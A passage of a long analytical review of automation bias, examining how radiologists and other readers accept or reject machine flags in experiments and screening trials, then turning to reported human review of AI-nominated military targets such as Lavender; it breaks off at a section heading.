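See and colleagues conclude that people did worse with entirely false boxes than they would have done with no help, but the table does not establish this. Its first row covers all 180 images, whereas the second covers only the 60 in which the program missed every vehicle. Those 60 may have been harder for people too. The three rows with boxes average about 80%, almost exactly the unaided figure, as one would expect if the boxes had no effect on accuracy. The volunteers had also seen the 60 images without boxes, so the researchers could have compared accuracy on those images with and without boxes, but they used the overall average instead.

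The confidence result is sounder because it comes from comparing the same images. Across all 180 images, the boxes left accuracy at 79% but raised average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4. In the terrain with the most clutter, confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 while accuracy went from 63% to 62%. See and colleagues regard the added confidence as an advantage for operators, but it would be a problem for anyone who uses an operator's confidence to judge whether an identification is correct.

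False boxes slowed these volunteers down rather than making them stop early, because every image contained a launcher and they had to point to it before moving on. The early stopping in the psychologists' experiments depends on people being able to answer that nothing is there.

See and colleagues also summarise a 1986 Air Force simulation that varied the number of false marks, which Nishikawa and Cole did not do in their mammography experiments. Operators correctly designated 67% of the targets without help. With the software's marks, they designated 93% when there were no false alarms, 90% with one per image, and 67% with three. In this task at least, three false alarms per image cancelled the benefit of the true marks. In another experiment from the period, participants found more than four false marks distracting and too few disconcerting.

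### Differences from target review

In these experiments, as in target review, a machine directs attention and a person decides. Together with the studies of radiologists, they make it unlikely that the drop in detection of unmarked items is specific to mammography. But they are much better evidence about what people overlook than about how people check the items a machine marks.

None of the researchers recruited serving imagery analysts. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers and staff at one air base, none of whom had used radar sensors in operations. Skilled analysts might depend less on a machine's flags. Kunar and Watson cite a study in which more experienced readers of mammograms relied less on the marks. But Taplin's radiologists were qualified professionals and still lost sensitivity on unmarked cancers.

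Wrong answers in the laboratory also harmed nobody, and people in one of the Warwick experiments took less than two seconds per image on average. A reviewer who knows that lives depend on the decision may take more care, but may also work under an urgency that the students didn't face. Laboratory results can't show whether the extra care or the urgency matters more.

A reviewer may also have a dossier that combines images with communications, movements and other records, and may have to judge who someone is or what a building is for. Yeh's participants did have to tell friend from enemy, but they only had to check which way a tank or soldier faced, left for friendly and right for hostile. A dossier gives a reviewer more chances to catch a mistake, but also more material to read as confirmation. Experiments with single images do not measure which effect is larger.

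The two military experiments did not test whether people reject a false mark. Yeh's first cues always led to a real target. See's volunteers could ignore a false box, but they could not answer that the image contained no launcher. The Warwick experiments come closer, because participants could say that a healthy image with a box was healthy. They wrongly reported cancer more often when there was a box, even after a strong warning, but they had learned to recognise cancers only minutes before.

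## Radiologists given deliberately wrong advice

The CAD studies mostly measured cancers that readers missed. They provide less evidence about how often readers accept a machine's wrong judgement, partly because a CAD mark only shows the reader where to look again. Software can also suggest a rating for the whole examination. Since 2023, several groups have tested what radiologists do when the software is wrong, in some cases using errors the researchers made up.

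### The Cologne experiment

Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means a normal breast and category 2 a harmless finding, and patients in both return to routine screening. Category 3 means a probably harmless finding and usually leads to another examination within months. Categories 4 and 5 normally lead to a biopsy. *Detection and Diagnosis of Breast Cancer Using Artificial Intelligence Based Assessment* uses a version of the scale in which the chance of cancer is at most 2% in category 3, between 2% and 95% in category 4, and at least 95% in category 5.

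*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI that suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The experience figures in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

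| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap was statistically significant in every group. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time when the advice was wrong, which surprised Dratsch, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). But that group had only five people, and the other 22 were close to beginners at reading mammograms.

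The readers did not copy every suggestion. Someone who did would have been right on 28 of the 40 test cases, or 70%. Based on the percentages in the table, the inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of cases and the very experienced readers on about 71%. The inexperienced readers scored below 70% because they followed most of the wrong advice and did not follow about a fifth of the right advice.

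### What the Cologne figures can and cannot measure

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between the last two columns combines two effects:

gap = gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice

Inexperienced readers were about 60 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice. If they would have been right 80% of the time on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by the full 60 points. If they would have been right only half the time, wrong advice lowered it by 30 points and right advice raised it by 30.

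The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave readers a reason to trust the system. A program that is right 70% of the time would get its first ten cases right only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). After those ten cases, a reader with no prior opinion of the program could sensibly estimate its accuracy at about 92%, using the standard rule (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2). Inexperienced readers rated the AI's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Deferring to the AI was reasonable for anyone who believed both ratings.

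Errors were also far more common than they should be in a product on sale. When errors are rare, readers have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong, so they might accept a larger share of them, as people did with the usually reliable red circles in the study by Moher and colleagues. But the total harm would probably be smaller because there would be fewer errors to accept. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes an experiment with a real AI system in which 12 radiologists read 150 examinations more accurately with the AI than without it.

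Scoring by exact category makes some of the errors look more serious than they were. Moving from category 2 to category 3 would send a healthy woman for an extra examination, not surgery, and the right choice between neighbouring categories is often debatable. The answers also did not affect any woman's care. Sánchez, who reviewed this experiment among others, concludes that such studies do not establish how much harm relying on AI causes or how long it lasts.

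### Advice that was too high and advice that was too low

Advice that is too high raises a false alarm and can lead to a commission error. Advice that is too low gives false reassurance and can lead to an omission error, as a missing CAD mark can. Only advice that is too high resembles a false target nomination.

In Dratsch and colleagues' study in Cologne, inexperienced radiologists followed advice that was too high significantly more than the others did. The inexperienced group averaged a bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Experience therefore seems to partly protect readers against false alarms.

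Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) compared the two directions of error more directly in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. They had 92 radiologists in Iran and Europe rate both breasts on 15 mammograms online. Of the 30 suggestions, four were one or two categories too high and four were too low. Accuracy was 78% with correct suggestions and 28% with wrong ones, close to the Cologne results. The two studies share authors and much of their design, so this agreement is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

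These radiologists rated the breast too high in 58% of decisions where the suggestion was too high, and too low in 73% of decisions where it was too low. A single breast could account for the difference. One of the four suggestions that were too high had no visible effect on the ratings, and if no radiologist followed it, the radiologists followed the other three about 77% of the time.

In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers let the first opinion stand in 201 of 394 readings (51%) when it was a false alarm. When the first opinion missed a cancer, they missed it too in 32 of 52 readings (62%). Both figures combine first opinions from people and from the AI, and both include cases the second readers would have got wrong anyway.

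*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 radiology residents in a simulation. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each case was a written report with no images, followed by a percentage risk of cancer and a sentence interpreting it. For each case, half the residents saw the right estimate and half saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Because every case appeared with both right and wrong advice, differences in difficulty between cases can't explain the results.

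| Correct management | Right estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, harmless cases (estimate too high) | 76% | 48% |
| Early residents, cancers (estimate too low) | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, harmless cases (estimate too high) | 92% | 92% |
| Advanced residents, cancers (estimate too low) | 88% | 96% |

False alarms lowered the early residents' accuracy by 28 percentage points, and false reassurance lowered it by 44. However, each accuracy figure is based on only 25 decisions, and the type of case did not significantly affect how often residents followed wrong estimates. Neither kind of error had much effect on the advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

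In all three comparisons, readers accepted false reassurance somewhat more readily than false alarms. None of the differences is conclusive on its own, but they are plausible because a false alarm usually gives the reader something to examine and reject, whereas the reader must find the cancer unaided to overrule false reassurance. If the same was true in Cologne, the overall drop in accuracy there somewhat overstates how readily radiologists accept a false alarm.

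### The same readers with and without advice

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan filled the main gap in the Cologne design. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart: once alone, once with an AI's suggested category, and once with the category plus a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas influenced the AI. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category.

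When radiologists saw the altered suggestion before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). Some of these would have been errors anyway, since the radiologists were wrong about 14% of the time when they read the unaltered cases alone.

When radiologists recorded an opinion before seeing the suggestion, they switched from a correct opinion to the wrong one suggested in 61 of 180 readings (34%). These errors can't have matched the suggestion by coincidence, because the radiologists had already reached the right answer. If about 86% of the first opinions were correct, as on the unaltered cases, radiologists abandoned roughly 61 of 155 correct opinions, or 39%.

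Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first reading as a safeguard, but it made little difference in their own experiment. It may still help with a different problem, radiologists cutting their search short. The published rates combine suggestions in both directions, so they don't show how often these radiologists accepted false alarms.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* isolates the effect of false alarms better. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false, such as harmless variations in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated only seven of 30 scans as unremarkable when shown these false findings, compared with 19 of 30 without them. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable either way.

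*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten mammogram readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with commercial software made by Lunit. The researchers selected cases on which the software had failed, rather than inventing errors. On 14 cancers the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. On 14 healthy cases it had falsely marked, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they made fewer false alarms with the software despite its false marks.

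One explanation is that experienced readers quickly recognise false marks. Their fixations on these cases were slightly shorter, at 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that the shorter fixations indicate a quicker and more superficial review. But a quicker review alone doesn't explain why readers did better than they had with no marks.

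The scores beside the marks may explain it. The software marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many of the marks could have had low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram with three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall when they read it without the software, and only two did with the software. They may have taken a score of 35 to mean the area was probably harmless. If so, some of these false alarms reassured readers, and the experiment doesn't show that readers would reject a false mark scored 95.

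### The effect of expecting cancer

An experiment at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm supports this explanation. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company but counted an examination as positive only if it scored at least 40. Three radiologists took part in double reading of 758 old screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer. They read the examinations first without the software and six weeks later with it.

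| After consensus | Original screening | Study, without AI | Study, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |

The study radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% in the original screening. Nobody had told them how many of the women had cancer, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common it was and became more willing to recall. The original readers also had information about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may account for part of the difference.

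The software had been calibrated for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and using it moved the radiologists' recall rates back towards those typical of such screening. When using it, they withdrew 168 of their own flags, including 57 on examinations that showed cancer or came from women soon diagnosed with it. They added only six flags, one of which was false.

This is weak evidence that radiologists resist false alarms, because the software raised very few. It flagged only 15 of the 379 healthy women but missed 118 of the 379 with cancer. The radiologists had already flagged 126 healthy women without it, probably including some of the same 15. The software therefore had few chances to cause a new commission error and many to cause an omission error.

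The same problem affects other experiments with enriched test sets. Readers who expect a lot of cancer raise many false alarms even without software, so the software has more room to remove false alarms than to add them. In ordinary screening, readers recall few healthy women, so false flags have more room to cause unnecessary recalls.

### How far the results agree

The experiments that separate false alarms from false reassurance differ in the size of the effect and, for experienced readers, in its direction. The table gives the share of harmless cases that readers judged or managed wrongly. The baseline is reading without AI, except for the text cases, where it is reading with a correct estimate.

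| Harmless cases judged wrongly | Comparison | With a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, inexperienced readers | 37% | 77% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced readers | 40% | 53% |
| Brain scans, very experienced readers | 37% | 37% |
| Text cases, early residents | 24% | 52% |
| Text cases, advanced residents | 8% | 8% |
| Mammograms, screening readers in Taib and colleagues | 79% | 61% |

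Inexperienced readers accepted false alarms in every experiment that tested them separately, and their errors rose by 28 to 40 percentage points in the experiments that included a comparison. For experienced readers, the change ranged from none to a fall of 18 points. Experienced radiologists in Cologne showed large losses, and the most experienced pair in Milan followed 30% of altered suggestions, but these figures combine false alarms with wrong advice in the other direction. The evidence that experts often accept a machine's false alarm is therefore much weaker than the headline results suggest.

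The groups are small, however, and not every study found that experience protected readers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in error between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography. Most of their participants read few mammograms, so the study may have included too few experts to detect a difference.

The form of the advice probably matters as well, because a reader can simply adopt a proposed category, while a mark with a low score leaves the decision open. Experience with the machine also matters. Readers in Cologne had just seen ten correct suggestions, whereas CAD users had seen thousands of false marks. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists rarely recalled women flagged only by the AI. DOTmed reports that they recalled 38.6% of women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, and 57.2% of those flagged by two radiologists.

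### Attempts to make readers more critical

Explanations did not reliably help readers resist wrong advice. In Milan, radiologists followed 36% of the altered suggestions without heatmaps and 18% with them. But the researchers had altered the suggestions by changing the category, and if they left the AI's heatmap unchanged, it would have fitted the original category better than the altered one. A heatmap from an AI that was really mistaken would reflect the same mistake. The heatmap readings also came last, when the radiologists had more practice.

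Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant benefit from heatmaps, or from adding a chart of the features that supposedly influenced the AI. Showing some participants a video about the pitfalls of medical AI beforehand made no significant difference either. Readers spent an average of 113 seconds on mammograms where they followed advice that was too high, compared with 79 seconds overall, so they were not simply hurrying. They may have taken longer because these cases were harder.

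In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers did better when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, correcting 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they did not know. They corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms on large, harmless calcium deposits, which are easy to recognise, but only 21% of its false alarms on harmless masses.

Encouraging readers to disagree more often would not be enough. When the radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, often because they had rejected good advice. Scepticism helps only if readers can tell which suggestions are wrong, and the early residents in the language-model simulation could do this only partly. Their median confidence was three out of five for wrong estimates and four for right ones, but they still chose the wrong management in more than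 half of the cases with wrong estimates.

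## Screening trials with modern AI

In most of the experiments with wrong advice, the software failed far more often than a commercial product would. Trials in ordinary screening measure whether software helps more than it harms at its usual error rate. So far, AI screening software has done so, unlike CAD in the United States, and these trials are the best evidence that people can work well with a machine's flags.

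### The Swedish randomised trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) ran at four sites of Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with a commercial program called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure with AI:

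1. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. The radiologist sees the score from the start. Examinations that score 8 or more also have marks, but these stay hidden until the radiologist switches them on at the end of the reading.
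4. The worklist labels roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
5. A radiologist can refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

The hidden marks follow the reading order on the old CAD labels. The visible score does not, because the researchers deliberately showed it early, hoping for what they call a "beneficial bias". A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations and common among high-scoring ones should be slower to recall a woman for a doubtful finding when the score is low and quicker when it is high.

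Sixteen radiologists read the examinations, and 14 of them had more than five years' experience. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so the better readers could not choose one group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier counts of recalls and readings.

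| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. They also did 44% fewer readings, the same reduction as in an interim report on the first 80,000 women.

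The rate of interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that the rate would be no more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. Interval cancers larger than 20 mm were also less common with AI (38 compared with 48), though the numbers are small.

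The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (P = 0.031) but needs careful interpretation, because radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that went unnoticed in the control group throughout follow-up, until the next screen or even longer.

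If all 65 cancers needed finding, the problem with measured sensitivity that Levman described makes AI look less useful than it was. Counting them as misses in the control group would lower the sensitivity of double reading from 73.8% to about 62% (262 ÷ 420). But some may have been growing too slowly to ever harm the woman.

The types of cancer found give some reassurance. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and low-grade DCIS did not increase. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, which rose from 67 to 100. Later screening rounds should show whether finding these cancers early reduces the number of advanced ones.

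AI's advantage seems to have grown during the trial. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the interim totals as 244 cancers with AI and 203 without. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves 94 with AI and 59 without among the last 26,000 or so women. Hernström's team suggests that the radiologists learned to use the software, and perhaps came to trust it as flagged women turned out to have cancer. The numbers are small, so the change could be due to chance.

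### Germany and Hungary

PRAIM, a German study, was much larger but not randomised. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the mammograms. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use viewing software with AI. The AI group included every examination for which at least one radiologist used the AI software.

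The program, made by the company Vara, tagged 57% of all examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. DCIS accounted for more than half of the additional cancers, and the increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. These results resemble those of the American CAD studies more than MASAI's do.

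The adjustment matters a great deal. In the raw figures, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without, and the AI group had more recalls, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. That habit can explain why the raw gain in detection was small, but not the higher raw recall rate, which may reflect differences between radiologists who used the AI often and those who rarely did. Eisemann's team tested its adjustment in several ways and the results held, but PRAIM is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of the team worked for Vara.

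*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of AI as an additional reader in Hungary. Two people read each mammogram as usual, and the AI could then send a case for further review. Over three phases, from a pilot at one centre to full use, this process detected 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women.

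*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a British study called GEMINI that used a similar order. The two ordinary readers, and a third who settled disagreements, could not see the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers looked at the case again with the AI's marks. Under the CAD labels, readers were supposed to finish their own search first, and this design enforces that order. These first readers can't be reassured by a missing flag because they never learn that it is missing, but they may still search less carefully because they know the AI will check after them.

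### How often readers overruled the AI

Radiologists in these programmes rejected many of the AI's flags. In MASAI, they were instructed to recall all women labelled extra high risk except the obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655. Recalling the other 400 could have added up to 400 false alarms to the 772 that occurred. Some of the 400 may have had cancer, but the trial's totals set only a loose limit on how many, since about 82 interval cancers appeared in the entire AI group.

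PRAIM recorded what happened after each alert:

| Safety-net alerts in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Shown after a radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious | 2,233 |
| Accepted by the radiologist | 1,077 |
| Followed by recall | 541 |
| Followed by a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

In PRAIM, radiologists changed their minds after 48% of the alerts, and at least one alert in 11 was for a woman with cancer. In the Texas study of CAD, radiologists accepted fewer than 3% of the marks. Nishikawa calculated that a CAD mark on an area the radiologist had passed over had about one chance in 2,000 of marking a cancer. The higher acceptance in PRAIM fits the idea that radiologists dismissed CAD marks because so few were useful.

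Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged some of them. The number of cancers among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected is also unknown, and only follow-up over two or three years can reveal it.

ScreenTrustCAD has the same gap in its data, and its radiologists seldom recalled women flagged only by the AI. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which used a paired design to compare reading by one radiologist and the AI with reading by two radiologists on the same mammograms. One radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women. The benefit could have been larger if the radiologists wrongly dismissed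 many of the AI's flags.

These radiologists also overruled the AI when it had not flagged a woman. According to AuntMinnie, they recalled 57.2% of the women whom both radiologists had flagged but the AI had not, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When the AI had flagged the woman too, they recalled 82.6%, and 34.2% of those recalled had cancer. So when the AI had not flagged a woman, that was a strong sign that recalling her would prove unnecessary, but the radiologists made only limited use of it.

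In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI replaced the second reader for the stored mammograms of 50,000 women, and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. Final accuracy was no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5%. The arbitrators improved specificity by rejecting the AI's false alarms, but they also rejected its flags on some women whose cancers later appeared between screens or at the next screen. Long-term follow-up made it possible to identify these cancers. Some may have been too faint for any person to confirm on the earlier mammogram.

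### Whether readers looked less carefully

Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on untagged ones and 99 seconds on those with a safety-net alert. This doesn't prove that the tag made them read faster, because examinations tagged normal are probably quicker to read anyway, and the viewing software without AI did not record reading times for comparison.

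A better test is to compare what radiologists found among the examinations tagged normal in the two groups. The software analysed the control group's mammograms as well, even though the radiologists there read them without its help. These rates come from the study's raw counts:

| Examinations that the software tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
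| Sent to a consensus conference, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The AI group's detection rate was a little over half the control group's. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. The tag may have made them less attentive, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The radiologists also sent as many of these women to consensus conferences as the control group did, which doesn't suggest that they were reading the examinations carelessly. Some of them may instead have switched to the other viewer, which had better zoom, when they noticed something suspicious, and so moved the cancer into the control group. Even if the tag caused all 16 misses, that is far fewer than the 204 cancers diagnosed after accepted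 alerts.

Eye tracking gives more direct evidence that AI changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 examinations with and without AI. Half of the examinations showed cancer. With AI, the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Total reading time hardly changed. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, so the narrower search did not worsen performance on average.

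Looking mainly where the software points might do harm when the software misses the cancer. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers missed many more of these cancers with the software than without it, and they made slightly fewer fixations per second on those cases (0.44 instead of 0.47). This way of reading works well when the software is usually right, but Taib's team had deliberately chosen cases where it was wrong. A trial like MASAI could therefore have good average results even if radiologists missed some cancers that they would have found without the software.

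According to RSNA, Gommers recommends training radiologists to question the AI's output, and her team is testing whether to show that output as soon as a case opens or only on request.

### What changed after CAD

The software became much more accurate. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 stored mammograms from British screening and counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months. The software alone had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The sensitivities are low because many of the cancers appeared years after the mammogram. In the British CAD trial, the software left only about a fifth of the healthy cases unmarked, so its specificity for whole examinations would have been about 20%.

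Fewer false flags probably matter as much as better detection. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* compared an AI program with older CAD. Among women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, CAD had marked 83% and the AI program marked 56%. PRAIM restricted alerts to the most suspicious examinations, which made false flags rarer still. A radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year with the AI viewer would see roughly 30 alerts, and about three would lead to a cancer diagnosis. At Nishikawa's odds, the same radiologist using CAD would have seen about five useful marks among 10,000 false ones. Three diagnoses a year are few, but a rate of about one in ten alerts gives a radiologist some reason to take each alert seriously.

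The AI's scores also changed how programmes use their staff. CAD marks gave radiologists more to check, whereas MASAI used the score to remove the second reading from more than nine in ten examinations. It kept the second reader for the examinations most likely to show cancer, and doubtful findings could still go to a consensus meeting. PRAIM kept two readers for every examination. American radiologists using CAD usually worked alone, so no colleague could catch a cancer they missed or reject a false alarm they accepted.

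The setting may also have contributed. MASAI and PRAIM took place in organised national programmes that record the outcome of each recall, and Vara monitored its software's predictions during the German study. Such monitoring can be necessary. When researchers connected Google's system to live screening at 12 British sites, its scores differed from those it had given stored mammograms, so they had to reset the threshold for flagging a woman. Without that check, the readers would have used software whose error rates had changed without their knowledge, much like the readers in the London experiment.

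### The contribution of the human check

MASAI simultaneously changed how many people read each examination, what they knew before they looked, whether they saw marks, and when they were instructed to recall a woman. The trial shows that this combination worked better than double reading in these Swedish clinics. It can't show how much of the improvement came from the software's accuracy and how much from the radiologists' judgement of its flags. The researchers would have needed a group in which the software decided alone to measure the effect of the human check, and a group in which radiologists saw the scores but not the marks to measure the effect of the marks.

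Eisemann's team recalculated the PRAIM results as if nobody had read the examinations the AI tagged normal. Detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Human reading of these examinations found 20 cancers and led to 1,905 recalls, or about 95 recalls per cancer. The human check probably contributed more among flagged examinations, because radiologists in MASAI dismissed 400 of the strongest flags and most of those women had no cancer diagnosis in the next two years.

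Larger trials will measure the effects of whole systems more precisely. The National Health Service has begun recruiting for the EDITH trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women in the United Kingdom, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. But even a trial that large can't isolate the value of the human check unless some flags go forward without being checked.

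## What reviewers of machine-nominated targets are reported to do

Public information about target review comes mostly from unnamed officers talking to journalists and from short official statements. The two best-described systems are Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which the American military used in its 2026 war with Iran. Lavender's reviewers reportedly had to judge whether a person belonged to an armed group, while Maven's reviewers mostly judge places and equipment.

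### The officers' account of Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it does not name. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reports that the software had at its peak marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers describe roughly this sequence:

1. The software gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, as Fortune (2024) also explains.
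2. Commanders set the score above which a person counts as a suspect.
3. A reviewer checks the marked person.
4. Tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerts officers when the person enters the family home (Longreads (2024) reprints this passage).
5. An officer estimates how many civilians a strike would kill and decides whether that number is acceptable.

Reviewers reportedly made more thorough checks at first. About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the software had flagged someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and handling dozens a day. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

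At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or one day's work for 26 people. But the 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of their own practice, and nobody outside the military knows how typical it was.

The check could also catch only one kind of mistake, the marking of a woman. Suppose ten of every 100 marked people are not militants. If five of the ten are women, the check removes them and leaves five mistakes among 95 approved targets, about 5%. If all ten are men, it removes none. The same officer said Hamas members often passed their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed whoever had the phone. A reviewer listening for a male voice would have approved most of these targets.

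### Where the 10% error rate came from

Abraham also reports that the army estimated Lavender's error rate by having intelligence staff manually check a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked. The staff judged that 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas. This figure is a positive predictive value, so it doesn't measure how many militants the software failed to mark. If it held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, though the investigation doesn't establish how many of those 3,700 the army attacked.

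With a sample of 300 people, chance would move the result by only three or four percentage points either way. How the staff decided who was affiliated with Hamas is a more serious problem than the sample size. They presumably relied on intelligence much like the data the software had used, so a phone carried by someone other than its presumed user could have caused errors in both. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser standard than being a fighter.

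One of Abraham's sources said that when commanders broadened the definition of a Hamas operative, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure therefore applies at best to the definition in use when the staff drew the sample, and the error rate may have been higher at other times.

### The Israeli military's reply

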